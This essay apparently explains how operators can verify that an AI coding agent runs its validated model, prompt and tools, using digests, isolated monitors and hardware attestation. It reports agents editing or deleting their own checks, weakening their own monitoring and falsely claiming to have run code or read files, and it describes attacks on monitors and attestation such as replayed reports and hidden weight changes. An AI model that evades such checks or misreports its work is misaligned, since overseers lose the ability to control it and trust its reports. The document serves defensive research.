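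A company that runs its own model can face the same problem. The serving program vLLM returns a "system fingerprint", which by default it builds once, at startup, from its version number and a hash of its configuration. An operator can replace the fingerprint with any text. It is therefore another declared setting rather than a measurement of the running model, and it would not reveal a precision mismatch like the one at Anthropic.

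Besides checking names, the scaffold can send test requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that uses the token probabilities some providers return with a reply, and can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. GPT-6 Astra does not return these probabilities, so for that model the company would have to compare replies instead.

Like models, tools can change their behaviour while their recorded version stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers. From day 22 onwards, the same seven tools behaved differently from their first runs, although no server's recorded version had changed. Some services fluctuate normally, so a changed result is not always a fault, but a lasting divergence is a reason to validate the tool again. At the payments company, for example, a new release of the test-running software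 might skip certain failing tests, while the agent's "run tests" tool would keep the same name, description and digest.

### When the scaffold has to ask a model

The scaffold cannot use a digest to decide whether "tidy up the refund logic" counts as bug repair. It could instead apply an exact rule to the agent's actions, such as blocking any edit outside the billing directory. But that rule would still allow the agent to build a new payment feature inside the directory.

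Developers can therefore have the scaffold consult a model. Since October 2026, the Agents API has included an option for a model to approve or deny tool and permission requests based on the intent of the conversation and the risk. The model reviews individual requests rather than types of task, but a task check would work the same way, with ordinary code calling a model and enforcing its decision.

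When a model does the reviewing, its verdict depends on its weights, instructions and serving stack, which can all change, so the reviewer also needs to be validated for specific conditions. If the company uses the same model as agent and reviewer, one unannounced change by the provider could affect both.

When most requests are legitimate, even a reviewer that rarely makes mistakes can also raise more false flags than correct ones. Suppose the agent receives 200 requests a day, of which 4 are not bug repair, and the reviewer catches 90% of those 4 but wrongly flags 3% of the others. It will raise nine or ten flags a day, about six of them false, and miss a request that isn't bug repair every two or three days.

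### The Grok incidents of May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, someone changed its prompt without authorisation, and Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat reported that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its prompt review process. If the scaffold had compared the prompt's digest with that of the last reviewed version, it would have detected the change on the next request, provided that whoever edited the prompt could not also replace the stored digest.

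Users and journalists noticed the odd replies and shared screenshots. xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts and promised a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The second incident shows why the check has to cover the finished prompt. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an xAI update to code upstream of the chatbot added outdated instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

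Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this instruction was missing from xAI's published prompt history, so the published prompt was only a declared setting. A digest of the stored prompt file could have matched all night, because other code added the extra instructions. A check for leftover text in the finished prompt would have failed on the first affected request.

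xAI staff observed the bad replies the next morning. In a post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), Grok's account credited X's users with helping the company identify the problem quickly. The same post spoke of updating the model, although the investigation later traced the fault to the upstream code. A failed prompt check would have directed the engineers to the right component from the start.

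### The faults at Anthropic

Unlike the Grok incidents, the serving faults that Anthropic described in September 2025 occurred while the intended model was running with the intended prompts. Some of its answers were worse, but the scaffold's comparisons of prompts, tools, notes and names would all have passed.

A check would have needed to know the configuration of the server handling each request to detect the misrouted ones, and only the serving stack had that information. Anthropic found that about 30% of the users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a consistently bad session while others noticed nothing. An average over all traffic would have made the problem look smaller than it was for the affected users.

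A separate fault that began on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. A scaffold could have caught many of these errors by checking for an unexpected writing system or trying to parse the code. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

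The compiler fault, which sometimes selected completely wrong tokens, was harder to detect. Someone with the model's weights would have had to run the same inputs through a trusted implementation and compare the results, as Karvonen and colleagues' verifier does. Even then, a single comparison might have missed the fault, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users caught these faults. The first began on 5 August, but Anthropic initially could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened its investigation only when complaints became more frequent in late August. It now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

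The problems with Claude Code in the spring of 2026 came from three changes to the scaffold, and the model service was unaffected. Two of the changes would have been easy to detect. The scaffold sends the reasoning effort as a setting with each request, so it could have compared that setting with a recorded value. Checking the system prompt against a recorded digest would have detected the added line.

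But Anthropic made both changes deliberately, so an alarm would only have prompted it to test again. It had tested the new line for several weeks and found no decline. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

The third change, the bug that kept erasing the agent's earlier reasoning, affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The system prompt and tools would still have matched the validated ones, but the scaffold could have found the bug by comparing each request with the previous one and reporting any missing history. Anthropic's code reviews and automated tests missed it, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Here too, users' reports led to the fixes.

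### When the agent can edit the check

The payments company's scaffold and its March record are files, and the agent's job is to edit files. Unless someone restricts the agent's commands, they run with the scaffold's permissions. If a digest mismatch stops the agent from working, the agent may treat it like any other outdated test and replace the expected value, even without a hidden goal. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, agents picked up a similar habit from ten sessions of harmless test repairs.

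Gertler and colleagues describe how an agent could gradually loosen its controls. It first edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval that the tool required. Each edit may look minor, but together they weaken the checks and widen the agent's powers. If the scaffold updates its reference values after every accepted edit, each comparison covers only the latest edit. A comparison with the original March record would show all three edits.

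The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own activity.

An agent can also make the check less informative without changing it. Qin and colleagues write that the more an agent rewrites its own skills, "the less its version string denotes". Over several months, the payments agent might write dozens of helper scripts and come to rely on them in every session. Its model name, system prompt and tool list would still match the March record, but much of its behaviour would come from scripts that no row of that record covers. The company could add a digest of the scripts folder, but that check would fail every time the agent saved a new script.

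Qin and colleagues propose letting an agent add skills freely as long as their effects stay within fixed limits, and requiring the operator's signature for anything that would widen those limits. This works only if the agent cannot produce the signature or bypass the software that requires it.

The payments company could store the check and the March record under a separate user account, where the agent's commands cannot change them. But the scaffold would still have to call the check, and an agent that can edit the scaffold can delete the call.

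## What does an isolated monitor add?

An agent can escape the check by deleting the scaffold's call to it, unless the agent needs something that depends on the check. The payments company can create that dependence with the isolated monitor, the small program on a separate machine. Each time the system's state matches the March record, the monitor issues a signed pass valid for ten minutes. The server that holds the company's code accepts changes only with a valid pass. If the agent deletes the call, it gets no pass and cannot submit changes.

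### Anderson's three requirements

The idea behind this arrangement dates from 1972, when a panel working for the US Air Force studied how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) assumes that one of the users is hostile and can write and run programs, including ones that change the operating system's security controls. A coding agent that runs commands on the machine holding its scaffold is in much the same position, even if it isn't hostile.

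The panel's answer was the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of permitted uses. Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

- nobody can tamper with it;
- it runs every time, without exception;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

GCOS III, an operating system of the time, did not meet them. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the machine suspended this limit while the operating system did work for the user, such as reading a file. The check therefore did not always run. The operating system itself did not qualify as the checker either, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Test teams had also broken into it several times.

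For the payments company, tamper-proofing means keeping the monitor's program and the March record on a machine where the agent has no account. The monitor's source code also has to be in a repository the agent cannot edit. Otherwise, an employee might have the agent fix a bug in its own monitor.

Making the check run every time is harder. The agent needs the ten-minute pass to change the code, but its test runs might also use a password for the payments database, which works without a pass. The scaffold might reach a second model over a network connection whose traffic isn't copied to the monitor. The company has to close each of these routes or put it behind the monitor.

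The size requirement limits what the monitor can check. Comparing digests and counting notes takes a few dozen lines of code. Deciding whether a request counts as bug repair requires a language model, and nobody can test billions of weights completely. A monitor that calls a model for this decision may still be useful, but that part of it is not a reference monitor in Anderson's sense.

### Why a small checker matters

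The *trusted computing base* of a protection is all the hardware, firmware and software whose faults could defeat it. "Trusted" means that the protection depends on these parts, even if they are unreliable. When the scaffold does the check, the trusted computing base includes the whole scaffold, every library it loads and every command the agent can run with the scaffold's permissions. When the monitor does the check, the trusted computing base no longer includes most of these.

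Suppose one fault per thousand lines of code survives testing, which is an invented figure. A scaffold of 300,000 lines would then contain about 300 faults, any of which might let an attacker disable the check. A monitor of 300 lines would have an expected 0.3 faults, so it would probably have none. It is also short enough for two people to read in full in an afternoon.

Anderson points out that when testers break into a system, they reveal a flaw, but when they fail, the system's security remains unknown. Only a complete analysis of its code can support the claim that a checker works, and people can do that only for small programs. For one small operating-system kernel, seL4, researchers have gone further and proved mathematically that the code meets its specification.

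The trusted computing base is always larger than the monitor's own 300 lines, because the monitor runs on an operating system with millions more. Special hardware can remove some of that code from the trusted computing base. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which runs many agents inside one *confidential virtual machine*, a virtual computer whose memory the processor shields from the cloud company's own software. Inside it, the processor enforces three levels of privilege. A monitor has the highest level, the software that manages agents and enforces policy has the middle one, and the agents and the language model have the lowest. A compromised agent therefore cannot write to the monitor's memory. Omega removes the cloud company's operating system from the trusted computing base, which still includes the chips and Omega's own software.

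### Attestation step by step

An isolated monitor can hash only what it receives, and it doesn't receive the model's weights. The weights are in the memory of the serving machine, which often belongs to the model provider. *Attestation* addresses this by providing a signed report, which another party can verify, of the software or weights a machine has loaded.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles involved in remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as an informational document rather than a binding standard. Four of its roles closely match the four jobs of the check.

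| Role | What it does | In the example | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | produces Evidence, a set of signed measurements | the serving machine | measuring |
| Reference Value Provider | supplies Reference Values | the evaluators who ran the March tests | keeping |
| Verifier | compares Evidence with Reference Values and issues a result | the monitor | comparing |
| Relying Party | decides what to allow on the basis of the result | the server that holds the code | acting |

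The document also defines an Endorser, usually the hardware maker, which vouches that the Attester can measure and sign reliably. The company did not need an Endorser for the scaffold's comparisons because it could inspect its own scaffold, but it cannot inspect the provider's machine.

With a common type of security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the process runs as follows:

1. When the serving machine starts, code in read-only memory hashes the next program, the bootloader, before running it. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system, which can in turn hash the serving program.
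2. Each digest goes into a register on the chip. Software cannot set this register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it.
3. The monitor sends the machine a *nonce*, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
4. The chip signs the register's value together with the nonce, using a key that never leaves the chip.
5. The monitor checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the register with the reference value from March.
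6. If everything matches, the monitor issues a pass, and the code server accepts the agent's changes.

Extending the register means replacing its value *R* with a hash of that value joined to the new measurement *m*:

**new *R* = H(old *R* ‖ *m*)**

After three programs have loaded, the register holds H(H(H(0 ‖ *m*₁) ‖ *m*₂) ‖ *m*₃). If someone has replaced the bootloader, *m*₁ is different, and so is every later register value. The replacement bootloader cannot undo this, because the machine recorded the bootloader's digest before running it, and finding further measurements that produce the expected value would require breaking the hash function.

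In attestation, a machine reports on itself, but the order of the steps keeps this from being a self-report. According to Birkholz and colleagues, a layer normally doesn't make claims about itself, because the layer below has already measured it. They also require the measuring part to be isolated enough that the measured part can't forge the evidence, whereas a model that checks itself has no such separation.

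*Attestable Audit (2026)* explains how a company can get a digest of weights that a provider wants to keep secret. The provider runs an open-source server program that hashes whatever weights it loads and puts the digest into the signed report. The chip measures this program but does not hash the weights itself. Because anyone can read the source code and confirm what the program does, the company can trust the digest without seeing the weights.

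In the same design, an auditing program runs benchmarks on the weights, for instance to test their resistance to instructions hidden in documents, and a certificate links the scores to the digest. *Attestable Audits (2025)*, an earlier design with almost the same name, also gives each user a signed statement that links the model, its audit score, the user's prompt and the reply. It lets a provider audit a quantized copy and deploy the full-precision model based on that result. This is a weakness, because Kaya's tests found that some 4-bit copies comply with harmful requests at different rates from their originals.

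If a provider offers no attestation, the company has to fall back on identifying the model from its answers.

### A loader that can refuse to start the model

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX (2026)* describes a complete loading check for a small language model with an adapter. The serving program and a manifest of approved digests are in a read-only part of a confidential virtual machine. Attestation covers that part, so any change to the manifest would change the machine's measurements.

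Before the model may start, the loader goes through every file that affects the model's output: the weights, the tokenizer that converts text to tokens, the configuration files and the adapter. For each one, it reads the bytes *b* into memory and enforces two conditions:

**H(*b*) = *h*** and **bytes passed to the model = *b***

Here *h* is the digest in the manifest. The second condition is easy to overlook. An ordinary program might hash a file, close it and then pass its name to the software that runs the model, which opens the file again. Someone could swap the file between the two openings. This loader hands over the same bytes it hashed and never reopens the file.

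A matching digest for the adapter is still not enough, because the serving program can apply an adapter more or less strongly. Each affected layer computes:

***f*(*h*) = *W*₀*h* + *λB*(*Ah*)**

In this formula, *h* is the layer's input, *W*₀ the original weights, *A* and *B* the adapter's weights, and *λ* its strength. If *λ* = 0, the adapter has no effect, even if every byte of it is correct. The loader therefore also checks that *λ* is 2, as it should be in this system, and checks the shape and type of all 392 adapter tensors (blocks of weights).

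A check on some of a model's files can miss a change in the others. *BadEngram (2026)* demonstrates an attack on models that look up part of their knowledge in a separate memory table. The attack leaves the table unchanged and alters the weights that blend its contents into the rest of the model, so a digest of the table still matches. A check against a signed manifest covering every model file passed the genuine model, rejected the altered one, and identified exactly the six tensors that the attack had changed.

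The reference digest can change often. In *INTELLECT-2 (2025)*, volunteers' machines around the world helped train one model, whose weights kept changing. The training machines published a new SHA-256 digest with each version. Each volunteer's machine hashed the version it had downloaded and, if the digest did not match, discarded it and moved on to the next one. The payments company could handle approved updates the same way, provided someone tests each version before publishing its digest.

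### Agent Trust Infrastructure

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured what happens with and without an outside check on the model, tools and prompt. ATI is designed for organisations whose agents send requests to one another. Its monitor, about 350 lines of Python, makes five groups of checks, which the researchers call planes:

- *identity*: the agent has signed the request with its own key;
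- *trust*: a recognised organisation has issued the agent's certificate;
- *attestation*: the model, tools and system prompt are the approved ones;
- *policy*: the agent's permissions allow each tool call;
- *accountability*: a signed log records every permitted action.

The attestation plane runs just before the agent's model does. It compares the running model with the approved model, the code behind the web search tool with the approved code, and a SHA-256 digest of the system prompt with the stored digest. It blocks the request if any of the three does not match.

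The researchers simulated a group of universities whose agents handle admissions, grades and financial aid. They ran most attacks 75 times, with three repetitions for each combination of five agent models and five wordings. The table gives the share of trials in which something stopped the attack.

| Attack | No defence | With the attestation plane |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
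| Someone changes the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the web search tool | 79% | 100% |

The 100% figures are expected from a program that compares two values and stops when they differ, so the figures without a defence are more informative. When the attackers changed the prompt or the tool, some models refused to follow the resulting instructions. When they replaced the model with GPT-3.5-Turbo, it did the job it was given in every trial. Nguyen and Husain explain that "nothing in the model can catch the swap". The original model is no longer running, so even perfect introspection would not let it report the swap, and the new model has received no sign that it is a replacement. This is the strongest argument against a self-check for the weights row.

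The checks are also fast. Together they take about 174 microseconds for a request with one tool call, while a typical model call takes seconds. Verifying signatures and certificates takes 151 of those microseconds. The attestation comparison takes 0.2 microseconds, excluding the time to hash the prompt.

However, the experiment tested the logic of the checks but not their isolation. All the universities, their agents and the monitor ran in a single process on one computer, so an attacker who controlled that process could have altered the monitor. The simulation also checked each request only where it first entered the group and did not attest agents that the request reached later. The monitor meets Anderson's requirement of being small enough to verify, but it is neither tamper-proof nor always invoked.

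Nguyen and Husain's results come from a simulation, which differs from the software they released for real use. In the released software, the calling agent's computer signs a report of what it is running. The monitor can detect a change made by ordinary software on an uncompromised computer, but not a false report from a compromised one. The researchers suggest hardware attestation as a remedy but have not built it. They also don't describe hashing the weights, so altered weights behind an approved model name would probably pass the check.

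The agent models were old and mostly small, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. This hardly affects the comparison of identities, but a current model might refuse a malicious prompt more than 27% of the time. For the prompt attack, the researchers measured only the two conditions in the table and inferred the results for the other stages from how the checks work. Their overall figure, a rise from 43% to 84% of attacks stopped, therefore mixes measured and inferred values.

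### Changes after the check

A digest taken at loading describes the weights at that moment. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models (2025)* lists ways to change them later, such as exploiting a memory bug in the serving software or attaching a device that writes directly to the graphics chip's memory. Security engineers call the period between checking the weights and using them a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap. A similar gap exists between hashing a file and reopening it, but this one lasts as long as the model runs.

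Hashing again before each request would narrow the gap, but an ordinary program takes about an hour to hash a terabyte of weights. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations (2026)* therefore hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that digest in every later report, so a newly signed report may contain a measurement that is weeks old.

*AttestLLM (2025)*, a design for models that run on phones and similar devices, checks a few layers at a time. A timer in a protected part of the processor regularly triggers a check of randomly chosen layers for a watermark that the developers have hidden in the weights. If the check fails, the device resets. Because the layers are chosen at random, an attacker can't know which ones to restore before a check.

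Suppose an attacker has altered one of a model's *L* layers and each round checks *k* of them. If a check always recognises an altered layer, the chance that the change is still undetected after *r* rounds is:

**(1 − *k*/*L*)ʳ**

With 32 layers, 2 checks per round and one round per minute, the chance that a substitution in one layer goes undetected is 14% after half an hour and just under 1% after 72 minutes. These checks are good enough to catch a lasting substitution, but an attacker who needs the altered weights for only one minute will usually succeed.

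The weights can also change openly while the digest of the released file stays the same. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the precision lost in 4-bit rounding. If the permitted values are 0.04 apart, every weight between 0.12 and 0.16 rounds to 0.14. Their method moves each weight only within its interval, so rounding the modified model reproduces the released 4-bit values exactly. On published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, the modified weights still contained 83–99% of a collection of new facts.

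A monitor that compared the released 4-bit file with its March digest would pass such a model. Liu and colleagues say that the modified model is a different function, and they do not claim that the original's validation carries over. They store the modification in a separate file, so an honest operator can record a digest for that file too. The reference value has to cover the weights the machine multiplies by, in whatever form it uses them.

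### Old evidence and evidence from another machine

A signature stays valid even after the evidence it covers is out of date, so a provider could save a good report from March and send it again in June. Birkholz and colleagues describe three defences: a trustworthy clock that stamps each report, a nonce that the machine must include in the report, and a shared identifier that a third party changes at regular intervals.

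These defences work only if the Verifier uses them. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, tested Veraison, an open-source Verifier. One of its schemes sent a nonce but never checked that it matched the nonce in the signed report it received. When Sokolov replayed an old report in a new session, Veraison still rated it as good. After a one-line change to the scheme and the addition of a rule that compares the nonces, Veraison rejected the same report. Sokolov found the same omission in the source code of Veraison's other TPM scheme, but the three audited schemes for other hardware did compare the nonces. The tests used a software TPM, but the fault does not depend on the chip because it was in the Verifier.

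A correct nonce proves only that the chip signed the report recently. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine may have taken the measurements long before, as happens with a digest from startup. The company needs to limit the age of the measurements as well as the age of the signature.

Fresh evidence can also come from the wrong machine. A provider might keep one server in exactly the March configuration, use it to answer every request for attestation, and let cheaper servers write the replies. This can also happen by accident. When Anthropic's router sent some requests to servers set up for longer inputs, a report from a correctly configured server would have been true but useless to the affected users. The evidence therefore has to be tied to the reply, either by using *attested TLS*, which ends the encrypted connection inside the machine that produced the report, or by including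 a hash of the request and the reply in each signed report.

### What a matching digest leaves open

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tie evidence to replies in this second way and explain what users should not conclude from it. A *guardrail* is a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs, and developers may claim to run one when they don't. Here the guardrail is public and runs in a protected environment that measures it at startup. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, inside the guardrail's wrapper. Each signed report contains the guardrail's digest and a hash of the request and reply, so users can confirm that this guardrail handled this reply.

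The researchers altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed report 100 times and the reply 100 times, and verification correctly failed every time. But Llama Guard 3, the guardrail they used for harmful content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and the 46% it missed would also come with a valid proof.

Jin and colleagues give two further reasons why proof that the guardrail ran is not proof of safety. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can study it and find inputs that get past it. The private agent is not measured, so if a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run commands inside the protected environment, the agent might bypass the guardrail while the digest still matches.

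The March record has the same limitation. If every digest matches, the company knows that it is running the system its evaluators tested, but not whether the tests were adequate. Anthropic's evaluations, for example, missed faults that its users noticed.

A match also does not show whether the tested conditions suit the present task. Suppose an employee asks the agent to build a new refund feature. The weights, prompt and tools are the same as in March, but the evaluators tested only bug repair. Omega explicitly assumes that a component behaves as its measurement implies once the system has validated it. That may be reasonable for a conventional program with a specification, but a language model's digest identifies the weights without specifying what they will do with an unfamiliar request.

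Attestation can detect some changes that the scaffold cannot. When Anthropic removed the workaround that had hidden its compiler bug, the scaffold's comparisons would all have passed, but a measurement of the serving program would have changed with the new release. The company would have known that the March results no longer described the software in use, though not whether the change was harmful.

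### Who checks the checker?

The code server relies on the monitor's passes, so a fault in the monitor would matter as much as a fault in the agent. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a Relying Party can ask the Verifier for evidence about itself before accepting its results. The monitor's machine would then act as an Attester, and another component, which would also need checking, would compare the monitor's digest with a reference value.

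Attesting the monitor's program does not establish which data it uses. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for a service that logs what an AI provider does with its users' data. A provider could run two copies of the genuine logging program, write to one and show users the other, and both would pass attestation. The researchers have each log generate its own secret key, which lets users confirm that they are reading the log the provider wrote to. Two genuine copies of the payments company's monitor could likewise hold different March records, so the evidence about the monitor has to include a digest of the record.

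This regress ends only where someone decides to accept a component without evidence, no matter how many checkers are added. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a *root of trust*. It is usually a chip, accepted because its manufacturer endorses it. In practice, the monitor stores the manufacturer's public key and accepts any report whose signature leads back to that key.

The manufacturer faces a similar regress. Someone has to put a signing key into each chip or certify the key that the chip generates. If the factory creates the keys and sends them to the chips in encrypted form, someone must already have securely delivered the keys used for that encryption. Birkholz and colleagues note that factories usually handle this by combining cryptography with physical protection, which in some cases means locked doors.

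Physical access can also defeat the chips after they leave the factory. SecurityWeek reported on TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the data passing between them. They used the recordings to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, including keys that sign attestation reports. They could then run work for a graphics chip outside the protected environment and still pass Nvidia's attestation. Someone with a signing key can sign a report describing any software. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a model provider or its data centre has. Attestation therefore protects better against a careless provider or an outside intruder than against a provider determined to defeat it.

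The monitor also depends on the people who set its reference values. It compares today's weights with whichever file the evaluators hashed in March. If they hashed the wrong file, or if someone had tampered with the model before they tested it, the monitor will treat the wrong weights as correct. *BadEngram* acknowledges that its signed manifest can't detect a model that was already malicious when the producer signed it. Anderson's panel faced the same problem with operating systems and concluded that the people who write and maintain the security software must themselves be cleared.

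Sokolov (2026) observes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that hardware attestation changes who must be trusted but doesn't remove the need for trust. The payments company no longer has to trust the agent, the scaffold or most of the provider's software, but it does have to trust a chip maker, whoever can physically reach the server, and a few of its own employees. Anyone who can sign a new March record can make the monitor pass any system, even one that was never tested.

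## When a model reports a check, what did the checking?

An employee at the payments company asks the coding agent whether it is fit for use today. The agent replies, "I am running in my validated configuration." At least five processes could have produced this reply, and two of them involve no check. To make all five possible, suppose the company runs the model on its own server, where a tool can reach the weights file, and the server sends signed attestation reports to the isolated monitor.

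### Five sources of one sentence

The sentence could be a *guess*. Training data contains many descriptions of AI products as tested and approved, so a model may describe itself that way when asked. The sentence could also repeat a *prompt line* that an engineer wrote in March. The model could have called a *file-hash tool*, which compared the digest of the weights file with the March digest. It could be passing on the *monitor's verdict*, which the scaffold had put in the prompt. Or the model could have an *internal sense* like the one Dai and Fan built to identify the number format.

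| Process | What it measures | What would make the sentence false | Who could cause a false "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | nothing | any departure from the March record | whoever trains the model |
| Prompt line | nothing | any change since someone wrote the line | anyone who can edit the prompt or the agent's notes |
| File-hash tool | the weights file on disk | different weights in the server's memory, or a change in another row | anyone who can edit the tool, its output or the stored digest |
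| Monitor's verdict | whatever the signed reports and copied traffic cover | a wrong reference value, or a change since the verdict | anyone who can sign a March record or write a fake verdict into the prompt |
| Internal sense | the number format | a format it misidentifies, or a change in another row | whoever controls the weights, the prompt or the conversation template |

Only the internal sense is a self-check. The monitor provides a relayed check, meaning that the model only passes on the result. The file-hash tool does too, but only if it returns "match" or "no match". If it returns a 64-character hash for the model to compare, the model does part of the checking and can misread the hash.

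Most of these processes also could not establish that the whole sentence is true. The file hash covers one of the seven rows in the March record, and the internal sense covers another. Even the monitor can only report the cheating rate from the latest test run.

### Tests that tell the processes apart

As long as the system matches the March record, all five processes produce the same true sentence. The company therefore has to create conditions in which their answers would differ. It can do this on a test copy of the agent, asking the same question many times in each condition because a model's replies vary:

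- **Remove the channel.** Delete the prompt line, withdraw the tool, disconnect the monitor or cancel the internal signal, and see whether the sentence still appears.
- **Change the label but not the state.** Edit the prompt to say that the configuration is unvalidated, or replace the weights file on disk without reloading it. Once the server has loaded the weights, the file is only a label for what is running.
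- **Change the state but not the label.** Load a 4-bit copy from another file and leave the prompt, the names and the original file alone.
- **Run a sham.** Go through the same restart, but load the same weights again.
- **Ask an outside observer.** Give another model all the text that the agent saw, ask it the same question, and compare its accuracy with the agent's over changed and unchanged runs.

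The table gives the expected answers to "Are you running in your validated configuration?" It assumes that only one process is operating and that a model without its usual channel reports uncertainty.

| Test | Guess | Prompt line | File-hash tool | Monitor's verdict | Internal sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the channel | yes (nothing to remove) | unsure | unsure | unsure | unsure |
| Change the prompt line | yes | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
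| Replace the file on disk | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| Load a 4-bit copy | yes | yes | yes | **no** | **no** |
| Sham restart | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Observer who sees only the text | as accurate | as accurate | as accurate | as accurate | less accurate |

Loading the 4-bit copy shows which processes depend on the running state. An observer can then tell the monitor's verdict from an internal sense by reading the prompt, because only the verdict appears there as text. Loading fine-tuned weights in bf16 would also separate the two, because the monitor would report a mismatch, while a model relying on a sense of precision would still report a match.

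Removing the channel is not a conclusive test, because real models often guess when they are unsure, as Dai and Fan's models did. If the model still produces the sentence after the monitor is removed, it may have relied on the monitor before and be guessing now. Feeding it a false verdict is a better test, since a model that relies on the verdict will change its answer. The experimenter may also miss a channel, such as the hidden source that gave some of Parikh's models the correct date.

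A sham shows how often the answer changes when nothing else has. This matters because a statement is evidence only if the model makes it more often when it is true:

**strength of evidence = P(statement | true) / P(statement | false)**

A guess that never varies has a ratio of 1, so it provides no information. In Ferrara's experiments, Mistral's reports of a change provided almost no information, with a ratio of about 1.06.

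### Reports of checks that never ran

A model's report of a check can also be a guess. In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code although it had no tool for doing so. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts during training. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure.

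Later agents still make such claims. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit or before a software release. Each set fitted into the model's context. The researchers checked the logs of the agent's tool calls and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

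The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs they claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they did not mention the unread files. The three GPT-5.6 models misled the user in one of these two ways in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The agents could have reported accurately without introspection, because each agent's context contained a record of the files it had opened.

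Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed more of the planted defects: 58%, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough reading difficult, so these rates do not apply to agent work in general.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that most evidence that agents' reports are unreliable comes from expert reviewers or a single model acting as judge. The count of unread files avoids this problem, although a model did classify what the agents had claimed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared agents' claims with re-derived results and found false claims of completion from every model, from 17 for Opus to 55 for Sonnet. Some of these claims came from runs that had passed in full.

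The scaffold can cause false claims too. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 older models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, 0% to 42.5% of runs ended with the model reporting tool results when no tool had run. Among the proprietary models, no tool ran in 469 runs, and in 462 of those the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same reply. The scaffold accepted the final answer and ended the session before running the tool. One Qwen model called tools in 61% of runs in this scaffold and in 93.5% with its native tool-calling format.

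At the payments company, the same fault could turn "I hashed the file and it matches" into a guess.

A tool that runs but fails can have a similar effect. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that never returned a usable value. Under a typical operator's prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool's status was "error". When the status was "ok", it invented a value, passed on a bad one, or gave a false reason for declining in 3.5% to 45.3% of cases, depending on the type of failure. This resembles changing a label without changing the underlying state, although the returned content also differed between the two statuses.

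Adding an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" for the retrieval before answering cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. The company's agent should likewise have an explicit way to report that a check did not finish.

### Receipts for tool calls

A more direct remedy is to compare the model's claim with a record that it cannot forge. In the system that Basu (2026) describes in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the scaffold runs each tool and signs a receipt:

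**signature = HMAC(key, receipt number ‖ tool name ‖ H(input) ‖ H(output) ‖ time)**

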